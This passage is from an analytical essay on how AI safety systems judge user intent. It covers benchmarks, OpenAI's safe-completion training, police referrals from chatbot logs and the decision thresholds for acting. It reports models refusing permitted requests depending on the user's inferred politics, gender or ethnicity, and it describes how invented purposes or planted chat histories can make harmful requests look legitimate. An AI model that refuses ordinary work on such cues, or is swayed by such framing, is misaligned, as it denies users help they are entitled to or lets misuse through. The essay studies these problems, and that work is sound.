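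The "true intents" in the title are readers' interpretations, since the annotators saw only the prompt and never learned who had written it or why. When two of them labelled the same prompt, their agreement on whether it was harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because the prompts were deliberately chosen to be difficult. But even perfect agreement would only mean that people read the text in the same way. If a harmless and a harmful user sent the same text, the annotators would have no basis for describing their intents differently.

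### Vulnerability and malice

More context about users could help an assistant distinguish between identical requests. But facts showing that an answer could hurt the user are easy to confuse with facts that make it more likely that the user wants to hurt someone else.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, study the first kind. In their example, a user shows an assistant a piece of baklava, and advice that suits most people could be dangerous if the user has a nut allergy and hasn't mentioned it. Their benchmark, MPS-Bench, has 5,181 scenarios based on 584 real photographs. Each scenario pairs a question with an invented user profile, which may include a health condition, a disability or an emotional crisis. The model receives the photograph and the question, while the evaluators also see the profile.

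Eight models, including GPT-5, answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information. No model scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas without the user's profile, and all of them improved substantially when given it. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because one of the five criteria is whether the advice is tailored to the user, which is hard without knowing anything about them. The low rate of questions is more informative, but every profile in the benchmark contains a risk, so the scores don't measure how often a question would waste an ordinary user's time.

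*Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that evaluators who know a user's circumstances rate the safety of answers differently from evaluators who don't. It then adds one, three or five facts about the user to each prompt to test how much realistic disclosure improves the answers' safety.

A user's nut allergy makes some advice more dangerous but is not evidence of malice, so the assistant should change its advice. If a user writes that he wants to poison his neighbour, the assistant should withhold help, and the company may also have to consider reporting him to the police. A system that combines signs of vulnerability and signs of malice in one risk score may treat a vulnerable person as a suspect, a flaw that Chicago's police score had.

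He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, built a benchmark, JudiBench, that keeps these judgements apart. Annotators label the user's intent separately from any danger visible in the image and from the danger that arises when the image and request combine. They then choose one of four actions:

- **Allow:** give ordinary help.
- **Warn:** help, but add a warning or restriction.
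- **Review:** ask for clarification or verification first.
- **Refuse:** withhold the prohibited help.

If a user asks where the lift is and their photograph shows flames, the danger is clear, so the assistant should warn them and explain how to leave safely. If another user asks whether to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the assistant needs to find out what kind it is. Neither user has shown any malice, so refusing would only leave them without help in a fire.

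Annotators chose the same action 86% of the time. Even He and colleagues' specially trained model often misjudged the combined danger. Its F1 score, averaged over the possible labels, was 53%, up from 6% for the model they started from.

### What a stated purpose and a chat history are worth

Asking the user works well for detecting vulnerability, because someone with an allergy has no reason to hide it, but less well for detecting malice. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether an assistant becomes more helpful when a user explains an innocent purpose after a refusal. In one type of follow-up, a language model plays the user and is told to make the question "sound safer and more legitimate", using details of the user's real situation. A malicious user could do the same with invented details.

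A user's explanation is strong evidence of harmless intent only if harmless users can give it much more easily than harmful ones. Anyone can type that they are a nurse, so a safety check that depends on the user being a nurse would have to verify the claim.

An assistant's memory raises a similar problem. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests assistants that retrieve information from earlier chats and finds that harmless memories can make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, an assistant that remembers months of questions about chemistry lessons might interpret a request for a dangerous recipe as preparation for class. Such a history is evidence of a harmless purpose if few malicious users have one. But a real teacher can have a harmful purpose, and an attacker can create the history in advance.

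Like Pollanen's surveillance system, an assistant that remembers more is also more likely to encounter coincidences. A person who has discussed thousands of subjects will probably have mentioned a few that look suspicious together.

### Refusals that depend on the user's identity

Personal context can also change an assistant's answer even when it has no bearing on the risk. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They used requests that the model sometimes refused. Each conversation began with a short biography, written by GPT-3.5, that revealed something about an imaginary user, such as age, ethnicity, politics or favourite American football team.

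Politics had a large effect on requests to argue for a political position.

| Position requested | Refusals for conservative users | Refusals for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was much more likely to argue for a position if the user probably already held it. It also seemed to infer users' politics from other details, such as the team they supported. The more a team's real fans lean Republican, the more GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals for those fans resembled its pattern for conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). It refused fans of some teams, such as the Los Angeles Chargers, more often for every kind of request.

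Li and colleagues also tested requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, younger users more often than older ones, and Asian Americans more often than other groups. The user's politics made no significant difference here.

The evidence is weaker for restricted information than for politics. Each group had only five biographies, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates. Some of the apparent effect of gender or ethnicity may therefore come from other details in the biographies. The biographies also reflect GPT-3.5's stereotypes, so the results don't measure how it treated real members of these groups.

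Newer models still show differences of this kind. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how often two of Meta's Llama models refused political questions from imaginary users. Refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. The models refused the same question more often when the user seemed conservative. For Llama 3.1 8B, race made a larger difference (17 points) than ideology (13 points).

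These studies show that a few words about a person can shift a model's behaviour without anyone having designed it to, although refusing to argue for a tax policy is not a judgement that the user is dangerous. In a gate that judges malice, each such shift would change the false positive rate for a whole group. Age is a partial exception because an assistant may have good reason to protect a child from some answers, but that is a judgement about the child's vulnerability rather than malice.

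### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI changed its approach in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed, and this could be unreliable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model refused a slightly different wording that asked for the same information but sounded more suspicious.

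The new method, safe completion, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. It has two stages:

1. **Learning from examples.** A model reads a request together with the safety policy and writes an answer. It can answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives. A second model removes the unsafe answers, and the model in training learns from the rest without seeing the policy.
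2. **Learning from a reward.** The model writes new answers, and other models score each one for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is r = h × s.

To use invented scores, a dangerous recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. The calculation doesn't require estimating whether the user is a pyrotechnician or a bomber.

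OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activities so that the test is no longer whether a request was for instructions for wrongdoing, but whether the answer "would materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Intent still matters if the user discloses it. When someone writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

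In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe completion. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same for benign and malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activities. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%.

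GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's mistakes were milder too. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenSafeIntent raises a doubt about general guidance, the middle option. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the 20 models' answers to dual-use prompts by type and found very few outright refusals.

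| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Specific help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. An overview without instructions can still reveal how an attack works or where a system is weak. Answers did much better when the assistant first turned the request into a safer task. For example, if a user asks how burglars defeat a lock, the assistant could help them choose a better lock.

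The table doesn't prove that changing the type of answer would make a model safer, because the models may have redirected the requests that had an obvious safe version and given general answers to the harder ones. The table also averages over 20 models from several developers, so it isn't a direct test of OpenAI's training.

The evidence from GPT-5.4 is more direct, because Uppaal and colleagues link its behaviour to safe-completion training. They took the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked it, without showing its earlier answer, whether the right response was full help, limited help or a refusal. It often correctly chose limited help or a refusal, so it could classify a request as needing care and still include dangerous details in its answer. It still had the highest usefulness score of the 20 models on dual-use prompts, which suggests that safe-completion training works better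 than most alternatives but is far from reliable.

Safe completion also can't remove the conflict when a harmless user needs the dangerous details themselves. When a licensed pyrotechnician asks for firing specifications, the model advises consulting the manufacturer. The method doesn't require guessing who is asking, but the professional still gets less help.

### Why benchmark scores are not error rates

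A benchmark score predicts a gate's errors only if the test cases resemble real requests in content and in how often each kind occurs. But most of these tests use balanced, invented or specially selected cases.

| Test | Source of the cases | Share that are risky or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench | GPT-4o and researchers | half |
| OpenSafeIntent | GPT-5.4 | one-third malicious and one-third dual-use, before paraphrases |
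| AIMS | an existing collection, filtered for difficult prompts | deliberately close to the boundary |
| MPS-Bench | invented profiles and questions about real photographs | all |
| DailySafe | invented conversations on topics that real users discussed | all |
| JudiBench | public datasets, experts and AI models | about a quarter of requests call for refusal |
| OpenAI's safe-completion test | ChatGPT users | every prompt is safety-related |

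Testing on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in real use, as it did in Abbasi and colleagues' tests. On the MSSBench chat questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised an alarm for 43.5% of the unsafe images and 5.2% of the safe ones, so about 89% of its alarms were correct. At the same rates, if only one real request in 1,000 came with an unsafe image, 0.8% of its alarms would be correct.

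F1 scores have the same weakness because they include the positive predictive value. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.84 when half the requests are harmful, but 0.14 when 1% are.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate depend on which cases the researchers chose, though not on the base rate. A model may catch fewer real attackers than invented ones, because real attackers can leave out their purpose. It may also raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than on AIMS or JudiBench, because most people's requests are clearly harmless. Researchers can't calculate a false positive rate from DailySafe or MPS-Bench, because every case in them involves a risk.

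OpenAI's test comes closest to real use because real people wrote the prompts. But a model sorted those prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the text alone, so the test can't show how many users meant harm. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that the model tended to label some dual-use prompts as malicious.

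## When chat records are reported to the police

Safe completion changes only what an assistant writes. If a chat suggests that a user may hurt someone, the company that runs the assistant can also ban the user or tell the police. A police report can do far more harm to an innocent person than a refusal can, and the company has to decide mostly from what the person typed.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

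Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some thought the messages indicated real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers declined, and OpenAI only banned the account. A spokeswoman later said a referral to the police required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

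On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police named Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old found dead at the scene, as the suspect. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

Once the name was public, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. The company has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it had not detected this account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed the account in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence on 26 February. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

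Banning an account in a borderline case like this one stops the company from seeing what the person writes next, which might have justified a referral. Other companies may hold evidence too. On the gaming platform Roblox, Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

### Target, means and timing

In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI (2026) describes how a chat reaches the police:

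1. Automated systems search chats for signs of a policy violation or harmful activity.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. In a small number of serious cases, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

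The process therefore has several thresholds, and the Tumbler Ridge account passed the one for a ban but not the one for a referral.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria for police referrals. Reviewers used to look for imminent planning, which is clearest when a user names a target, a means and a time. OpenAI may now refer someone who hasn't discussed these details if there are other signs of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

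To see why the change matters, suppose half of the people planning an attack mention the target in their chats, half mention the means and half mention the time. If these are independent, only one in eight mentions all three, so a rule that required all three would miss the other seven. Someone who knew the rule could also avoid a referral by leaving out the date.

A named target, a weapon and a day help reviewers distinguish a plan from an outburst. A man who types that he could kill his boss has named a target, but no weapon or day. Without those details, reviewers have to rely on other cues, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly how much weight it gives each one. The three details are not much help with fiction, because a thriller writer may supply all of them.

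O'Leary wrote that the new criteria were introduced "several months" before her letter, so they may have been in force before the attack. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed again the accounts it banned under the old criteria.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company had typically made 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. If both figures count the same thing, the yearly rate has risen roughly 27- to 53-fold. The looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, but better detection and more users could also contribute.

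OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products, so the total is still only about one referral for every 6 million users. The false positive rate is therefore tiny even if every referral was a mistake. The positive predictive value, which is the share of referrals that were correct, could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The count doesn't measure sensitivity either. Suppose one weekly user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning serious violence. If all 200 referrals were correct, OpenAI would have found 17% of them. If the true number were 12,000, it would have found less than 2%.

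Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many users or conversations they came from. The most useful missing figures are these:

| Missing figure | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Chats that the automated systems flagged | How many cases reviewers have to sort through |
| Cases that people reviewed and dismissed | How much the human review narrows the list |
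| Referrals in which the police confirmed a threat | Positive predictive value |
| Referrals in which the police found no threat | How many people a mistaken report affected |
| Attackers whom OpenAI did not refer | Sensitivity |

OpenAI publishes detailed counts of some other reports. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such material and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI therefore approached the police about violence far more often in three months than governments made emergency requests to it in the preceding six.

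Outsiders can't easily test police referrals themselves, though they can test the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. A similar test of police referrals would require someone to fake a murder plan, which could bring armed officers to the tester's home.

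### A guilty plea in Florida

The best-documented referral concerns Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Palm Beach County, Florida. In March 2026, he began writing to ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. He described his ex-girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. "I will kill her by the end of this month," he wrote, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

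The Korean reporter 박 (2026) describes an American man who was arrested after he told ChatGPT about a plan to kill a woman and OpenAI reported him (*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He planned to wait in the car park of a sports facility and shoot her if she rejected him. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns.

OpenAI reported Zhou, a Florida man, to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). By then he was also threatening the woman's family. An officer who read the messages thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. When the police checked on the woman, she told them that Zhou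 had harassed her by phone, text and social media after the breakup, and she had kept screenshots.

Prosecutors charged Zhou with aggravated stalking, written death threats and unlawful use of a phone, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three. Under the plea deal, the court withheld a formal finding of guilt, and he avoided both prison and a felony conviction. He received eight years' probation, which 박 reports includes electronic monitoring for the first two.

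The woman's screenshots are the strongest evidence that OpenAI was right to report the man. They came from a different source than the chats and showed that he was already harming her. They don't show whether he would have killed her, and his probation will make that even harder to know.

The case is also a poor test of the looser criteria, because Zhou had named a target, a means and a time. It raises a separate doubt about speed. If he set his deadline in March, as 박 and Asia Business Daily report, it had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the messages. The news reports don't establish when OpenAI told the FBI, so the delay may have occurred before or after that.

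### Anthropic's report of a user

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has also reported a user to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of Carli Michelle Heller in Bonita Springs, Florida. She had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. Heller faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence.

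The sheriff said that she admitted using Claude like a "diary". That could make the threat more believable, because people often write honestly in diaries, or less believable, because they also use them to express feelings they never act on. A conviction might not settle whether she would have carried out the threat, since the charge concerns what she wrote and a court may not need to decide what she would have done.

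### A disputed arrest in Brazil

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as examples. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

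According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. None of this shows that the referral was a mistake, but the case is a weak example of a disrupted plot while whether there was a plot is still in dispute.

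The police in Florida also received Zhou's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which can change how a message reads. For example, "I wait by his car with the knife" is fiction if ChatGPT had just asked what the villain does in the next chapter, but alarming if it had just asked how the user's day went. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation, so the police may be judging the same words with less context than the company had.

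Clearly mistaken referrals are less likely to become public than successful ones. An arrest produces charges and court records that reporters can read. If officers visit a novelist, look at the manuscript and leave, there may be no public record, and the novelist may not want to publicise the visit. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, unsuitable for estimating an error rate.

### Responses short of a police report

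On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several milder measures, which it said would begin to appear within weeks. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so they require no judgement of intent. The same is true of a new limit on practical weapons information for users whom the system takes to be under 18.

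Other changes do depend on such a judgement. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information they could misuse. If someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define a warning sign. The company said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

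The more cautious answers make sense when the evidence is weak. A crime writer who has spent weeks on a shooting scene might get a vaguer answer to a question about locks, which is annoying but much better than a visit from the police. Ending a chat is harder to assess. It could interrupt someone who is talking himself into an attack, but if the chat had continued, ChatGPT might have calmed him down or directed him to help.

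OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It is supposed to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### Should companies report more people?

Some OpenAI employees wanted the company to alert the authorities more often, while its legal team argued for protecting users' privacy, according to Inshorts. Apart from the severity of the harm, a good argument for the employees' side is that a company sees only what a user types, while the police can speak to the person's family, look for weapons and ask a possible victim what has happened. A referral can therefore work as the first stage of a screen whose second stage uses different evidence, as it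 did with Zhou. This works less well when the chats name no victim, which are the cases the looser criteria were meant to include.

In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. No US law obliges the provider to do so. Van Dort proposes requiring companies to send serious threats to a tip line, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. US companies already have to report child exploitation material in a similar way.

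Independent experts would have less reason than a company to protect the company's reputation, but they would still have to guess what people mean from what could be a huge number of messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's own reviewers as a "tiny group" that already cannot keep up with the volume. Van Dort concedes that mandatory reporting might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

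The main argument against a lower threshold is that people write about violence for many reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that conversations about violence may be fictional, historical, political or personal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,200 users are planning serious violence and another 1.2 million write something violent enough to reach a reviewer.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
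|---|---|---|
| Share of planners whom the company refers | 50% | 75% |
| Share of the others whom it refers | 0.1% | 1% |
| Correct referrals | 600 | 900 |
| Mistaken referrals | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 7% |

Under the looser threshold, the system finds 300 more planners, but the police also visit 10,800 more people who meant no harm, or 36 for each additional planner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from missing a planner compared with a mistaken police visit.

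A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Van Dort warns that police may startle people when they arrive, which can lead to escalation. Police handcuffed the four students at Kenwood High School because of an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. When a referral comes from a chat, the officers may arrive expecting a murderer.

People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may also stop talking about them if they believe the police could read the chat. Some of them might have accepted ChatGPT's suggestion to see a doctor. Others would probably move to an assistant that nobody monitors, so the company would lose the warning signs as well. This could cancel some of the benefit of a lower threshold, but the size of the effect is unknown. It could be small if most users don't know, as Heller apparently didn't, or don't care that a company may read their chats.

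Companies also have their own reasons to report more people. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). In a letter from members of Congress, Foushee and Thompson (2026) urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to act immediately on reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides. Missing an attacker can seriously harm a company, while a mistaken referral mostly harms the user. The company therefore has a reason to lower its threshold for reporting even if the change does more harm than good.

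### What one missed attacker can show

OpenAI's old criteria for reporting users to the police missed a person who went on to kill in Tumbler Ridge. Any threshold that keeps most innocent people from being reported will also miss some attackers, so one miss doesn't show that the threshold was too high.

Judging that requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025. If there was one other, referring both would have meant one mistaken report, which almost everyone would accept. If there were 10,000 others and none of those users hurt anyone, the same rule would have sent the police to 10,000 innocent people. The facts of the Tumbler Ridge case would be the same either way. The employees who urged a referral may have been right on the evidence they had, or they may have urged referrals in many other cases that came to nothing.

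The benefit of a referral is uncertain too. The attack came about eight months after the ban. The police might have visited, found grounds to act and prevented the attack, or they might have found nothing that allowed them to intervene.

One weakness of OpenAI's assurance that its new criteria would catch the account is that the company already knew which account they had to catch. Hank Asher's list of 1,200 names, which he drew up after the September 11 attacks, has the same weakness. A fairer test would have reviewers apply the criteria to all the accounts considered in June 2025, without telling them which user later attacked, and count how many other people they would have reported.

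## How the costs of errors set the threshold

We can use decision theory to calculate the lowest probability of harm at which a gate should act, based on how bad it would be to miss an attacker compared with sending the police by mistake.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a person will cause serious harm if nobody acts. If the gate acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FP (the cost of a false alarm). If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN (the cost of a miss). Acting is better when its expected cost is lower:

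(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the gate should act when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is ten times worse, the gate should act above about 9%, and if a miss is 1,000 times worse, above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this rule for computer classifiers and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

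An alarm with a low positive predictive value can therefore still be useful. In the earlier example of a million uses, a flag raised the probability of malice to 0.099%. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, acting on every flag almost breaks even. If a miss is 2,000 times worse, acting on every flag is worthwhile, even though about 999 of every 1,000 flagged people are harmless.

Both costs must be measured from the same starting point. Elkan's example of getting this wrong is the cost table in a well-known set of German loan data, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though a refusal leaves the bank with the same money in either case. The designer of a gate can make a similar mistake by counting the same shooting twice, as a gain if it is prevented and as a cost if it is missed. This doubles the weight of the shooting and roughly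 halves the threshold.

### When acting does not prevent the harm

The rule assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e of it, acting against a harmful person saves e × C_FN, and the threshold becomes:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

The table assumes that a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm.

| Share of the harm that acting prevents | Threshold |
|---|---|
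| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |

If acting would prevent no harm, it isn't justified, however probable the harm is. The share of harm that acting would prevent is often unknown. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, police might have visited and found no grounds to intervene.

Doctors use a similar correction when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) divides the harm of a treatment by its effectiveness, so a less effective treatment needs stronger evidence of disease. The paper also warns against counting the same risk twice, which is easy to do with intent. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of intending an attack, and one in five people with that intent would carry it out. The designer can use a 2% probability of harm with the full cost of an attack, or a 10%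 probability of intent with a fifth of the cost. Using 2% with a fifth of the cost would count the one-in-five chance twice and make the danger look a fifth of its actual size.

### One weak signal and three responses

C_FP depends on the response, so a gate needs a separate threshold for each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people who take a guarded rifle out of a car in a car park means to shoot someone. A camera reports a movement with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability to about 0.1%. In the table, one unit is the cost of briefly questioning a harmless person, and a life is worth 1,000,000 units. The last column shows the expected benefit of each response at that 0.1% probability, minus the expected cost of a false alarm.

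| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Share of shootings prevented | Threshold | Net benefit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 9 |
| Have a person review the footage | 50 | 20% | 0.025% | 150 |
| Lock the gun, counting only inconvenience | 500 | 80% | 0.06% | 300 |
| Lock the gun, counting self-defence | 5,500 | 80% | 0.7% | −4,700 |

If a false lock is only an inconvenience, locking the gun is the best of the three responses, even though 999 of 1,000 locked guns belong to harmless people. But a person whose gun locks while someone is attacking them may die. If this happens to one in 200 of the harmless people whose guns lock, as in the last row, it adds 5,000 units to the average cost of a false alarm. Locking is then far worse than doing nothing, and the review becomes the best response.

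A stronger signal doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Aiming a rifle at somebody is much better evidence of an attack than taking it out of a car, but people also do it to defend themselves. If half the harmless people who aim at someone need the gun to survive, a false lock costs about 500,000 units on average, and the threshold rises to 38%. The designer therefore has to estimate the cost of a false lock for the people each signal flags. An average over all gun owners would be far too low for people aiming at someone.

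### False alarms at school

Schools provide some of the best records of the harm false alarms do. About 1,500 US school districts use software from Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students, according to an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school devices and accounts. Gaggle's employees review what it flags and alert the school if the problem might be serious.

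The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, switched Gaggle on in November 2023. In its first few weeks the software made 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts and nine were urgent, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district's older keyword filter, which was still running, produced 546,572 detections over the same period. Gaggle was far more selective, but staff still received more alerts than they expected, many of them outside working hours. The superintendent apologised to them, though he said some alerts had probably saved lives.

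Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press article, that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts over a later ten-month period. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. That leaves a positive predictive value of more than a third, which is high compared with most of the gates in earlier sections. This is partly because the software looks for common problems such as bullying and self-harm as well as rare attacks, and because an alert could be worth reading without being an emergency.

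Most of these false alarms led to an awkward conversation for a student. Administrators questioned one student who had written "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Staff called in a photography class because the software had mistaken ordinary pictures for nudity and deleted them. Some false alarms may do a little good, since a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that alerts help her get to know students she hasn't met.

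The same kind of alert had much worse consequences for a 13-year-old in Tennessee. In August 2023, after friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, she joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in jail overnight, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had recently passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". When a law leads to an arrest instead of a talk, each false alarm does much more harm, so the threshold for triggering that response should be higher.

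Alerts can also lead to compulsory treatment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of the hospitalised children were in real danger. For a child who was, the stay may have been worth it, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

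The benefits are much harder to measure than the number of alerts. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such monitoring measurably reduces either, and a 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Without an estimate of how much harm the alerts prevent, a district can't calculate its threshold, even if it knows how much harm each false alarm does.

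### Costs beyond the person flagged

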